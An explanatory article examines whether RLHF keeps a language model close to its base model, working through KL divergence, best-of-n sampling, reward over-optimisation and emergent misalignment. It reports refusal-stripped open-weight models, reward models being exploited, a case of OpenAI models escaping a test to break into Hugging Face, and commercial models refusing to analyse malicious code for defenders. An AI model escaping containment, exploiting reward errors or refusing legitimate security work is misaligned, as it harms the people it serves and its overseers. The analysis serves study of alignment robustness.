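# How close RLHF leaves a language model to its base model, and whether that makes alignment easy to reverse

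## The claim that alignment is a small and reversible change

Developers build a conversational language model such as ChatGPT or Claude in two phases. In the first, pretraining, a neural network learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large body of text, most of it from the internet. The result is called a base model. In the second, alignment training, the developers train the base model further to answer questions, follow instructions and decline requests they consider harmful. This produces a tuned model.

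In its early forms, alignment training used a small fraction of the compute that pretraining did, and its best-known method, RLHF, penalises the model for straying far from its starting point. Many readers have concluded that alignment changes the base model only slightly and can be undone with little effort. This is a practical worry as well as a theoretical one, because thousands of people now alter published models to stop them refusing requests.

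### From base model to assistant

A base model continues text. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives an example from Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model published by Meta. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model supplies George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, a treaty on plant breeders' rights, and 2009 being a common year starting on a Thursday. Tülu 3 405B, a tuned model, responds to the same words with two sentences that name Bush and give the dates of his two terms. Both outputs contain the correct answer, but they differ in where the text stops and what sort of document it resembles.

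The standard recipe for turning a base model into an assistant comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which describes how OpenAI's base model GPT-3 became InstructGPT. In the first step, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learned to imitate replies that hired labellers had written for about 13,000 prompts. The labellers then ranked several model outputs for each of about 33,000 prompts, and a separate network, the reward model, learned to predict which output they would prefer. In the final step, reinforcement learning, the SFT model wrote replies, the reward model scored them, and the training algorithm made high-scoring replies more likely. The last two steps together are called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

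The reinforcement learning step penalizes the model for drifting from a frozen copy, called the reference model. At every token, the algorithm compares the two models' probabilities and subtracts from the score according to the gap, measured as a KL divergence (an average log-ratio of the probabilities). According to Lambert, most RLHF implementations still use such a penalty in 2026, and the reference model is most often the SFT model. So the penalty usually limits drift from a model that already differs from the base model, a detail that the popular version of the argument tends to omit.

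Direct preference optimization (DPO), a 2023 variant, trains the language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected replies, without a separate reward model. It too measures the model's changes against a frozen reference. Newer recipes add another stage, in which the reward comes from an automatic check, such as checking the answer to a mathematics problem.

### The argument in premises

When OpenAI announced InstructGPT in *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), it suggested that RLHF "unlocks" capabilities GPT-3 already had. RLHF used less than 2% of the compute and data of pretraining, so OpenAI reasoned that it had limited ability to teach the model anything new. A year later, *LIMA* (2023) called this idea the superficial alignment hypothesis. It holds that a model's knowledge and capabilities come almost entirely from pretraining, and that alignment teaches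 it "which subdistribution of formats should be used" with users. If so, a small set of examples should be enough to align a model, and *LIMA* tested this with 1,000.

Both are claims about where a model's abilities come from. The claim about safety goes further, and it helps to have its steps apart:

1. The tuned model's output distribution is close to the base model's.
2. So the base model's behaviours, including those that alignment training was supposed to suppress, remain available in the tuned model.
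3. A small intervention can bring back a behaviour that remains available.

Therefore alignment is easy to reverse.

There is some support for the first premise. Ouyang and colleagues showed GPT-3 and InstructGPT a short program and asked what one of its lists was for. GPT-3 wrote four multiple-choice options and stopped, while InstructGPT explained the list, though not quite correctly. They had chosen the prompt to make a point, but they also noted that GPT-3 answers this question about half the time. On that prompt, at least, training made an existing behavior more consistent.

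Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, bring together three kinds of more systematic support for the claim. A few examples can adapt a base model to a new task, as can changes to a small share of its parameters or, sometimes, a well-designed prompt alone. They compare these methods by the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on a task using the model's weights. Nobody can compute that length exactly, but any program that works sets an upper limit. They tested models of 3 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics, translation and instruction following, and on some of these tasks a program of 151 kilobytes, about the size of one photograph, was enough for strong performance.

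The same experiments also give evidence against the claim. For a model fresh out of pretraining, the programs typically had to grow to megabytes or gigabytes before performance levelled off. After post-training (alignment training together with any other late-stage training), far shorter programs reached the same level. So the later training does store something in the weights, even if a description of it would be short. Also, program length measures how far a model is from a skill, not how far apart two models' output distributions are. To avoid the safety sense of "aligned", Vergara-Browne and colleagues write "adapted" instead. Even if we know that a model is a few kilobytes away from good arithmetic, we know little about how far it is from giving up its refusals.

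*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) addresses safety more directly. The method isolates the part of the change from alignment that a simple linear layer at the model's output can absorb, and adds only that part to the base model. In the tests, this eliminated unsafe and toxic responses. It recovered an average of 58% of the gain on a set of school mathematics problems and 78% of the gain on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. These results suggest that the change in safety behaviour is more superficial than the improvement in mathematics.

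Lambert thinks the hypothesis was a product of its time. He accepts that a few thousand examples can change a model a great deal, but thinks people drew the wrong lesson from this, one that becomes less accurate as developers use more compute in the later stages of training. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model from January 2025, used 147,000 GPU-hours for reinforcement learning, about 5% of the 2.8 million used for pretraining. By 2026, a single experimental run in research on scaling such training can use 10,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours. He expects the view that post-training merely draws out what is already in the base model to hold only for light recipes. This objection weakens premise 1 as a general statement about current models, but it is less persuasive about refusals. Most of the added compute goes into reasoning and tool use, so the way a model does mathematics could change a lot while its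 refusals stayed as shallow as before.

Premise 2 is missing a step at the word "so". Closeness is an average over many outputs, and harmful requests may contribute very little to it, so a model could be close to its base model overall and still respond very differently to those requests. "Available" is also ambiguous. It might mean that the model still produces the behaviour once in a million samples, that it would do so after some retraining, or only that the relevant knowledge is still somewhere in the weights. "Small" in premise 3 is ambiguous too, because an intervention can be measured by training examples, compute, altered parameters or the words in a prompt, and it may be tiny by one measure but large by another.

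The conclusion could also be true even if the premises are false. Refusals might be inexpensive to remove for some reason unrelated to how close the tuned model is to its base. Removing them for a few dollars therefore supports the conclusion directly, but it is not evidence for or against premise 1.

### Three things called "reverting"

The conclusion is ambiguous as well, because people say that a model has reverted in at least three different situations.

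The most common reversal is refusal loss, in which a tuned model stops declining harmful requests but may keep nearly everything else. Samuel Hunter, a scientist at a counterterrorism research consortium in Nebraska, described such altered models in Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026). He was struck by their bubbly persona, which greeted a plan for a bomb as a great idea. That is one man's impression, but he is plainly still describing an assistant, since it takes turns, addresses the user and responds agreeably. A base model might just as easily have continued the request as if it were a forum thread.

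Returning to base is a much stronger condition than losing refusals. It means that the tuned model's whole output distribution comes to resemble the base model's again, including its rambling continuations. To establish this, a researcher has to compare the two models' probabilities over many kinds of text, especially harmless text; counting harmful answers is not enough. In one respect, a full return to base would be less alarming than the loss of refusals alone, because the model would also lose its tuned obedience to instructions. When Ouyang and colleagues explicitly asked for toxic text, InstructGPT produced far more of it than GPT-3 did. OpenAI warned that learning to follow instructions may make a model easier to misuse, and that models would have to learn to refuse some instructions. Anyone who wants the behaviour of Llama 3.1's base model can use that model directly, since Meta published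 it too.

Fine-tuning can also produce harmful behaviour that the base model did not show. Researchers have found that training on a narrow set of bad examples can make a model misbehave on unrelated subjects, an effect they call emergent misalignment. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) counts a response as an instance only if it is misaligned, coherent and outside the domain of the fine-tuning data. The last condition excludes, for example, reckless financial advice from a model that was trained to give it. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tested whether changing what models read during pretraining could prevent the problem. Some of the resulting models had much lower rates of misalignment before fine-tuning, but all four models became misaligned after fine-tuning on each of three narrow datasets. "Reverting" does not describe this change well,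 at least in the models that had shown little misalignment before.

When fine-tuning appears to change a model's character, it may instead have amplified existing behaviour or damaged the model's general capability. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) compares eight open-weight models after fine-tuning on thirteen datasets, and scores eight behaviours separately. Deception was already common before the fine-tuning, with starting rates between 0.46 and 0.70, so an increase in deception amplifies existing behaviour. Ministral-3-14B had the highest overall susceptibility, but it had also lost a good deal of its general capability, which may explain part of its score. However, Gemma-3-4B lost about as much capability and was only moderately susceptible.

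The benchmark reports refusal rates separately from the eight behaviours, and they are best kept separate in the wider debate too. A model that stops refusing in a study has not necessarily reverted to its base model, and any bad behaviours that a model acquires may not have been latent in it beforehand. A model could also move much closer to its base in style, with longer and looser replies, while still refusing just as firmly.

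### Who can intervene

How easily someone can reverse alignment depends on their access to the model. An ordinary user of a closed model can only write prompts. A cleverly worded prompt sometimes gets the model to comply with a harmful request, but it doesn't change the weights, its effect ends with the conversation, and the developer can watch for such prompts and train the model to resist them.

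A customer of a fine-tuning service has more control over the model and can make changes that persist from one conversation to the next. The customer supplies the training data, but the developer runs the training and keeps the altered weights on its own machines, so it can screen the data before training, test the altered model and withdraw it.

Open-weight models lack those checks. In *Open Language Models*, a Harvard lecture, Lambert (2026) defines open weights as trained weights that the developer releases for anyone to download and run, whereas fully open source also includes the training data and code. Whoever has the weights can train them further or edit them directly, in private and as often as they like. Hall points out in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* that a company with a closed model can revise its safeguards as new risks appear, while users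 of an open-weight model can remove them.

Many people remove refusals from language models. In May 2026 Michigan Public counted over 6,000 models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, that had been edited to remove refusals by one recent method of changing the weights, up from about 600 in 2024. The work once required a senior specialist, but can now be done on an ordinary laptop. In late April members of the US House of Representatives attended a demonstration of such models. The count measures how many of these models are available, not how much harm they do. Many may be near-duplicates, and nobody can see what people do with a model on their own computer. Some uses are legitimate, such as security research and police simulations of attacks.

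The quality of the models open to this treatment has raised the stakes. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, judged that it was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, with overall capabilities similar to those of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from six months earlier. Its successor, GLM-5.3, followed in August and scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known security vulnerabilities. That put it ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Chinese open-weight models are also widely used. Hall cites a Mozilla report that they made up seven of the ten most-used models on the marketplace OpenRouter in August.

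Refusals can also hinder defenders, which complicates any wish to make them permanent. In July, OpenAI models escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, which set off the dispute over open models that Perrigo (2026) describes in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*. Hall reports that when Hugging Face investigated the attack, the commercial American models it tried first refused to analyse some of the malicious code, so it turned to a Chinese open-weight model.

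## What KL divergence measures and what a small value permits

People who describe a tuned model as close to its base model usually mean that the two have a small KL divergence (named after Kullback and Leibler, who introduced it in 1951). A small value permits more change than most readers would expect. For example, a tuned model that never shows a behaviour can be only about one nat away from a base model that shows it two-thirds of the time.

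### Definition and direction

For a given prompt, a language model assigns a probability to every possible reply. The KL divergence between two models P and Q compares those probabilities reply by reply:

KL(P || Q) = Σ P(y) · ln [ P(y) / Q(y) ]

The sum runs over all replies y. Since P(y) weights each term, the result is the average log-ratio over replies sampled from P. It is zero when the two models give every reply the same probability and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and one nat corresponds to a probability ratio of e, about 2.72. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) interprets the result as the amount of evidence an observer who watches P's replies can expect to gain that P wrote them rather than Q.

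Swapping P and Q changes the answer, sometimes by a lot. Take a base model that complies with 68.6% of harmful requests, the rate that researchers found for one published base model, and a tuned model that complies with 0.1%. If complying and refusing are the only two outcomes, then:

KL(tuned || base) = 0.001 · ln(0.001/0.686) + 0.999 · ln(0.999/0.314) ≈ 1.15 nats

KL(base || tuned) = 0.686 · ln(0.686/0.001) + 0.314 · ln(0.314/0.999) ≈ 4.12 nats

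The tuned model almost always refuses, but a refusal is only 3.2 times as likely from the tuned model as from the base model, so it is weak evidence of which model produced it. Someone watching the base model will soon see a compliant reply, which is much stronger evidence because it is 686 times as likely from the base model as from the tuned one.

RLHF puts the model being trained first in the KL divergence because the algorithm samples from that model. Lambert calls this the reverse direction in *Lecture 10*. Supervised fine-tuning minimises the forward KL, KL(data || model), because its samples come from a fixed dataset.

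The figure of 1.15 nats is a minimum for these requests. Sorting replies into two bins discards information, which can lower a KL divergence but never raise it (the data processing inequality). If the tuned model also words its refusals differently from the base model, the divergence over whole replies is larger.

### From tokens to replies

A model writes a reply one token at a time, so the probability of the reply is the product of its next-token probabilities, and the log-ratio of two models' probabilities for the reply is the sum of the per-token log-ratios. The KL divergence for a whole reply is therefore the expected sum of the per-token KL divergences over replies sampled from the first model. Even a small average of 0.01 nats per token adds up to 3 nats over a 300-token reply.

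Cohen and colleagues showed that a modest total KL divergence can allow a large change in behavior. They trained an agent built on Mixtral 8x7B, a base model, to play a teacher in a written conversation, while the unmodified Mixtral played the student. The agent earned reward when the student's replies sounded positive, and its total KL divergence was limited for each conversation of 256 tokens. With a limit of 20 nats, or less than 0.08 per token, it learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and an empty reply counted as neutral, which earned half the maximum reward. Most of the divergence came in the first few turns. After that, the base model would also have predicted silence, so continuing added almost no divergence. GPT-3.5 Turbo, acting as judge, preferred the base model's teacher to the silent one 89% of the time.

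Longer conversations with the same total KL budget have a lower per-token KL, but they did not make the agent behave more normally. Empty replies were about as frequent as in shorter conversations at 10 nats, and more frequent at 20 nats. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise practitioners to think in terms of total KL.

### Estimating it from samples

Nobody can compute the sum over all replies, because there are infinitely many. The standard method is to sample replies from P, score each one under both models and average the log-ratios. The estimate is right on average, but it varies from sample to sample and can be negative, which the true value never is.

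To prevent negative estimates, many RLHF libraries use a variant that John Schulman proposed in 2020, which adds Q(y)/P(y) − 1 to each log-ratio. The added term averages zero, but the variant works badly when the tuned model has suppressed something the base model does often. In the example above, nine in ten samples of 100 replies from the tuned model contain no compliant reply. For those samples, the plain average gives 1.16 nats, close to the true value, while Schulman's variant gives 0.47. The variant's estimate is low because more than half of its long-run value comes from the one reply in a thousand that complies, where Q(y)/P(y) is 686.

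Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, observed this kind of failure. They tuned a small GPT-2 model to write positive film reviews and measured its divergence from the original model, using 512 prompts and 4,000 samples for each. The plain average gave 6.76 nats, with a standard deviation of 0.16 at one sample per prompt. Schulman's variant gave 6.28, with a standard deviation of 2.54. The failure came from negative reviews, which the original model wrote readily but the tuned model hardly ever wrote. Their own method samples the replies but computes the exact KL over the whole vocabulary at each position. Its estimates are never negative, and their standard deviation was only 0.11.

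All of these methods need samples from the first model. According to the documentation for PyTorch's *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate*, an implementation of Schulman's variant, the result on tokens from any other source is still nonnegative but does not estimate the KL divergence in either direction. Scoring the two models on a fixed set of texts from a third source therefore does not measure the KL divergence between them.

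### A scale for nats

Best-of-n sampling helps illustrate the unit. The model writes n replies, a reward model scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. The model's weights stay the same, but the distribution of replies the user sees shifts towards high scores.

The size of the shift has a short derivation. Rank every reply by its score, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. A single sample has a uniformly distributed rank u, while the best of n has density n·u^(n−1). The average of ln(n·u^(n−1)) under that density is:

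ln n − (n−1)/n

The formula gives 1.20 nats for n = 8 and 3.17 nats for n = 64. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that the formula, which papers had long quoted as an exact value, is an upper bound, and that it is nearly exact when the n samples are unlikely to contain the same reply twice. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) extended the result to other measures of divergence, including KL in the opposite direction and the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one event.

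| Replies sampled | KL(best-of-n \|\| model), at most | KL(model \|\| best-of-n), at most | Total variation, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| 8 | 1.20 | 4.92 | 0.65 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 58.8 | 0.92 |

The KL divergence between the tuned and base models on harmful requests is 1.15 nats, about the same as you would get by sampling eight replies from the base model and keeping the best one.

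Selection alone could produce the tuned model's refusal rate. Suppose a reward model gives all refusals the same high score and all compliant replies the same low score, with ties broken at random. The user then sees a compliant reply only if all n samples comply. For n = 18, the chance of that is 0.686^18, or 0.11%. The formula gives an upper bound of 1.95 nats for 18 samples, but the actual divergence is 1.15 nats and stays below 1.16 for any n. Beirami and colleagues give a similar example with a fair coin, where the formula's value grows without limit as n increases but the actual divergence stays below ln 2, about 0.69 nats.

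### What it costs to remove a behaviour

The ceiling of 1.16 nats is an instance of a general rule. Let p be the probability that the base model shows some behaviour on a given prompt. The cheapest way to remove the behaviour altogether is to delete those replies and scale up all the others in proportion, so that each remaining reply becomes 1/(1−p) times as likely as before. Every reply the new model can produce then has the same log-ratio, and the average is simply:

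KL(tuned || base) = −ln(1−p)

By the data processing inequality, no other way of removing the behaviour gives a smaller KL divergence. For p = 0.686, the divergence is 1.16 nats. Real language models give every token some positive probability, so in practice the behaviour's probability stays slightly above zero, and the tuned model in the example has a divergence of 1.15 nats.

Making the behaviour universal costs −ln p by the same reasoning, and comparing the two is instructive.

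| How often the base model shows the behaviour | Nats to remove it | Nats to make it universal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.001 | 6.91 |
| 1% | 0.01 | 4.61 |
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 68.6% | 1.16 | 0.38 |
| 99% | 4.61 | 0.01 |

Removing a rare behaviour adds almost nothing to KL(tuned || base), while making a rare behaviour common adds a lot. If the base model could never produce a reply, no tuned model with a finite KL(tuned || base) can produce it either, which is why Cohen and colleagues still prefer KL to total variation as a safety constraint. A small KL(tuned || base) is therefore decent evidence that the tuned model has not gained behaviours the base model lacked. Premise 2 of the reversal argument requires that the tuned model still has all the base model's behaviours, and a small KL(tuned || base) is poor evidence for that.

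A small KL(base || tuned) would support the premise better, because this divergence grows without limit as the tuned model's probability for one of the base model's common behaviours approaches zero. In the example it is already 4.12 nats. Neither direction bears on the weaker reading of "available", which requires only that the relevant knowledge survives somewhere in the weights.

The same calculation applies to undoing the change. With the model after each change as the first argument and the model before it as the second, the KL divergence is 1.15 nats for going from 68.6% compliance to 0.1%, and 4.12 nats for going back. Reversal is the larger change by this measure. But KL divergence measures changes in probability, and a developer would have to run experiments to find out how many training examples reversal takes.

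A small KL does limit how much the probability of any behaviour can change. By Pinsker's inequality, which Mroueh uses for bounded rewards, the total variation distance is at most √(KL/2). If two models differ by 0.01 nats on a particular prompt, no behaviour can differ in probability by more than about 7 percentage points on that prompt. At 1.15 nats the limit is 76 points, which allows the 68.5-point drop in the example.

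### Averages over prompts

Published KL figures are rarely for a single prompt. Beirami and colleagues define the KL divergence between two models over a distribution of prompts as the average of its values on the individual prompts.

Suppose one prompt in 100 is a harmful request, and the tuned model behaves exactly like the base model on the other 99. KL(tuned || base) is 1.15 nats on the harmful requests alone, but its average over all prompts is 1.15/100, or about 0.01 nats. That is a small fraction of the 0.19 nats that best-of-two sampling can produce. The average KL(base || tuned) is also small, at 0.04 nats. A researcher who measures KL on ordinary traffic will therefore find the two models almost identical, even though the tuned model has nearly stopped complying with harmful requests.

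The average KL divergence can also be large even though refusals have hardly changed, for instance if alignment training changes the tone and layout of every reply. To learn about refusals from KL divergence, a researcher has to measure it on prompts that call for a refusal.

The choice of reference model also matters, because two small KL divergences, from one model to a second and from the second to a third, do not guarantee a small KL from the first to the third. Cohen and colleagues prove that two models can each be arbitrarily close to a third and still have infinite KL from each other. A milder version of this problem affects RLHF, whose reference is usually the SFT model. Suppose the base model gives a particular page of text a probability of e^−1000, which is not unusual for a specific page. An SFT model that writes this page once in 10,000 replies, and otherwise copies the base model,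 is 0.10 nats from it. An RLHF model that writes the page once in 100 replies is only 0.04 nats from the SFT model but 9.9 nats from the base model. A small KL to the SFT model in a training log therefore does not by itself limit the distance to the base model.

### Very high reward at almost no KL

Developers penalise KL during RLHF mainly because reward models make mistakes, and they hope that a model kept near its starting point will stay where those mistakes are small. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the reward as the true usefulness of a reply plus an error, and shows that whether this hope is justified depends on how often extreme errors occur.

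A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. Kwa and colleagues prove that when rewards are heavy-tailed, a model can have an arbitrarily high average reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the starting model.

A made-up example shows how a small KL divergence can allow a large rise in average reward. Suppose the chance that a reply scores above t is 1/t³ for t of 1 or more. Most replies then score between 1 and 2, the average is 1.5, and the chance of a score above a million is one in 10^18. Suppose training raises that last chance to one in 10,000 and keeps the relative odds of all other replies the same. The average score rises above 100, since one reply in 10,000 contributes at least a million. The KL divergence is roughly 0.0001 · ln(10^14), or about 0.003 nats. If those enormous scores are errors, users gain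 nothing, because 9,999 replies in 10,000 are what they would have been and the reward model has scored the remaining one wrongly.

Mroueh shows that when rewards under the starting model have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, the average reward can rise by at most √(2·KL) standard deviations. At a KL divergence of 0.003 nats, that limit is less than a tenth of a standard deviation.

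The theorem assumes that errors are heavy-tailed and true usefulness is light-tailed, but not that the two are independent. It shows that bad models exist at tiny KL, not that training will find them, and Kwa and colleagues say the outcome depends on how training proceeds. They also prove that if error and usefulness are both light-tailed and independent, and usefulness has no upper limit, the best model under the KL penalty becomes arbitrarily useful as the penalty is relaxed. They think that independence probably fails in practice.

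Their experiments suggest that the errors in current reward models are light-tailed, which is the safer case. They sampled tens of thousands of token sequences, scored them with two open reward models and found the scores mostly consistent with light tails. They also searched for sequences with unusually high scores. A model that produced the highest-scoring one 1% of the time would be 13.35 nats from Llama 2 Chat and would gain less than 0.03 in average reward. However, the search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences, and light-tailed rewards make light-tailed errors likely but don't prove them.

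### Chi-squared divergence as an alternative

KL charges for the logarithm of a probability ratio, so a reply that becomes a trillion times as likely costs only 28 nats each time it appears. Chi-squared divergence charges for the ratio itself:

χ²(P || Q) = Σ P(y) · [ P(y)/Q(y) − 1 ]

In the made-up case above it comes to about ten billion, where KL was 0.003. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, propose using it in place of KL. They assume that the reward model's score has a correlation r with true usefulness on outputs from the starting model. With both gains in standard deviations, they prove that:

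true gain ≥ (1/r) · [ gain in score − √((1 − r²) · χ²) ]

Under this bound, the reward model can be badly wrong about replies that the starting model rarely gives, as long as the tuned model does not move far towards them. With r = 0.8 and normally distributed scores, best-of-8 sampling raises the score by 1.42 standard deviations at a chi-squared of 3.3, which guarantees a true gain of at least 0.4. Best-of-64 sampling raises the score by about 2.3 standard deviations, but its chi-squared of 31 makes the right-hand side negative, so the bound no longer guarantees any gain.

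The correlation is the hardest assumption to verify because nobody can observe true usefulness directly. In their RLHF test, Laidlaw and colleagues used a larger reward model as a stand-in for it. The SFT model scored 16.37, and a model trained with no penalty scored 9.16. The best KL penalty gave 16.81 and the best chi-squared penalty 16.94. Almost all the improvement over training with no penalty came from using either one. The difference between the two penalties was smaller than the variation between KL runs, although the chi-squared runs were more consistent.

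*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) reaches the same recommendation from a different starting point. It studies training on a fixed set of preference data, as in DPO, where the risk is that the data contain little information about some replies. It guarantees a result competitive with any model whose typical replies the data cover well. The guarantee assumes that people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, in which the odds of preferring one reply to another depend only on the difference between their underlying rewards.

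Using chi-squared instead of KL makes little difference when measuring how far suppressing a behaviour moves a model from its base. Deleting a behaviour of base probability p makes every other reply 1/(1−p) times as likely, so the chi-squared divergence is p/(1−p), which is almost the same as the KL divergence when p is small. The tuned model in the running example has a chi-squared divergence from its base of 2.18 on harmful requests, and of 0.02 when averaged over a mix with 99 ordinary prompts for each harmful one.

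## Why RLHF tends to stay near its starting model

There are two reasons to expect RLHF to leave a model near its starting point. The training objective usually includes a penalty on KL divergence from the starting model, and the model learns from replies it wrote itself. Experiments with a negligible penalty, or none, have also ended close to the start, although popular accounts attribute the closeness to the penalty.

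### The objective and its optimum

For a given prompt, RLHF with a KL penalty looks for the model π that maximises:

J(π) = E[r(y)] − β · KL(π || π_ref)

Here r(y) is the reward model's score for reply y, E is the average over replies sampled from π, and π_ref is the reference model. The coefficient β is the amount of reward subtracted for each nat of KL divergence from π_ref.

Without the penalty, the best π would give all its probability to the single highest-scoring reply. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) call this distribution collapse in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. It would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly, because any probability on a second-best reply lowers the average reward.

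With the penalty, the optimum has a simple form:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why this is the optimum, take logarithms and solve for the reward, which gives r(y) = β · ln[π*(y)/π_ref(y)] + β · ln Z. Put that into J, and the π_ref terms cancel:

J(π) = β · ln Z − β · KL(π || π*)

The first term is the same for every π. The KL divergence in the second is never negative, and it is zero only when π equals π*.

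An exponential is always positive, so the replies with nonzero probability are the same as under the reference model. The relative odds of two replies change by a factor of exp(gap/β), where the gap is the difference between their scores, so replies with equal scores keep their relative odds. A gap of 1 multiplies the odds in favor of the higher-scoring reply by about 2.7 at β = 1 and about 22,000 at β = 0.1.

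A gap of 1 is a mild preference. On the reward model scale in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), it predicts that people would choose the higher-scoring reply 73% of the time. Suppose a reference model complies with 68.6% of harmful requests, as in the earlier example, and every refusal scores 1 point more than every compliant reply. The optimum then depends on β as follows.

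| β | Odds of refusing multiplied by | Compliance at the optimum | KL from the reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 44.6% | 0.12 |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 22.8% | 0.44 |
| 0.1 | 22,000 | 0.01% | 1.16 |
| 0.001 | 10^434 | effectively zero | 1.16 |

At β = 0.1, giving up compliance raises the model's average reward by 0.69 points and adds a KL penalty of 0.12. A KL penalty therefore does little to preserve any common behaviour that the reward model scores poorly, since removing the behaviour adds so few nats of KL divergence. The guarantee that no reply drops to zero probability also matters little in practice, because in the last row nobody would ever see a compliant reply, however many samples they drew.

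### The penalty as Bayesian updating

Korbak and colleagues read the formula for π* as Bayes' rule. The reference model is the prior, the reward supplies the evidence, and the optimum is the posterior. In their example, r(y) is the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive. With β = 1, the optimum is the reference model's distribution conditioned on the text being inoffensive. Lowering β to 0.1 is equivalent to conditioning on ten independent judges all finding the text inoffensive.

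On this reading, RLHF with a penalty is a form of variational inference, which approximates a posterior with the closest distribution that a given kind of model can represent. This also makes precise the claim that RLHF only selects among existing behaviours, because a posterior just reweights what its prior already contains. But strong evidence can make the posterior almost completely different from the prior, so this selection can still change behaviour drastically.

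Korbak and colleagues also argue that RLHF succeeds because of the penalty rather than the pursuit of reward. They say that reinforcement learning degenerates without the penalty, while methods that minimise a divergence without reinforcement learning work well. Their theory describes where training would end if it reached the optimum and the network were flexible enough to represent it. Real runs stop earlier, and they concede that the theory does not yet explain a regularity that Bai and colleagues found in how reward rises during training.

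### Reward and the square root of KL

Bai and colleagues at Anthropic trained models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. They skipped the supervised stage on human-written replies and started from language models trained to behave as if a fixed prompt preceded every conversation, so their starting point was closer to a base model than InstructGPT's was. They set β, the weight of the KL penalty, to 0.001. The KL divergence typically stayed below 100 nats, so the penalty typically took less than 0.1 points off the reward, and they suspected that the penalty might be unnecessary.

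For much of training, reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. When models of different sizes shared a reward model, their plots of reward against that square root were roughly parallel lines.

Bai and colleagues explain this with a series expansion. Write the tuned model as π_ref(y) + ε·δ(y), where δ is the direction of change and ε its size. The changes δ(y) must add up to zero because probabilities add up to one, and this removes the first-order term from the KL divergence. What remains is:

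KL ≈ (ε²/2) · Σ δ(y)²/π_ref(y)

change in reward = ε · Σ δ(y) · r(y)

When RLHF changes the starting model by a small amount ε, KL divergence from that model grows with ε². Reward grows with ε, because nobody had optimised the starting model for that reward, so there is no reason for it to sit at a peak. Reward therefore grows with √KL. This approximation holds only for small changes, so the straight line seen when reward is plotted against √KL suggests that most of RLHF stays within that range.

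People ask whether RLHF teaches new skills or concentrates the model on some of its existing behaviours. The paper calls this question "perhaps ill-defined" and suggests sharpening it by counting a change as the selection of existing behaviours for as long as reward stays linear in √KL.

However, a straight line is weak evidence that the change is small. Suppose that scores under the reference model follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The optimum π* then raises the average score by σ²/β and lies σ²/(2β²) nats from the reference, so the gain is exactly σ·√(2·KL) at any distance. At 50 nats, the average reply scores ten standard deviations above the old average, a level that the reference model would reach about once in 10^23 replies. That is a large change, even though the line is still straight. Whether it counts as selecting existing behaviours depends on how that phrase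 is defined.

The same paper reports that many of the team's earlier models gave the same exaggerated responses to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. When Bai and colleagues scored one model separately on harmlessness and helpfulness prompts, its harmlessness score was in the upper tail of the training data and its helpfulness score was in the normal range. Their explanation is that a reply such as "I can't answer that" already scores very well, so the model only has to learn which requests are harmful. A single run, with a single KL figure, had pushed refusals about as far as they would go but left room to improve helpfulness.

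### What the penalty does during training

A reward model can give a higher score to a reply that is no better. Bai and colleagues split their preference data in half and fitted a reward model to each half. They then trained a language model against one reward model and checked it with the other. The two reward models' scores agreed up to about 150,000 training samples, after which the one used for training gave higher scores. Researchers call this over-optimisation. The language model exploits errors in the reward model, and its score keeps rising after its real quality has stopped improving.

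Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect without paying human judges for every comparison. A reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for the humans and labelled 100,000 pairs of replies. Smaller reward models learned from those labels, and the researchers then optimised language models against the smaller ones, by reinforcement learning or by best-of-n sampling. The score from the large reward model, which they treated as the truth, rose at first and later fell. With d = √KL, these curves fitted well:

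true reward, reinforcement learning = d · (a − b · ln d)

true reward, best-of-n = d · (a − b · d)

The coefficients a and b depend on the method and the size of the reward model. Larger reward models had a smaller b, so the later decline was gentler.

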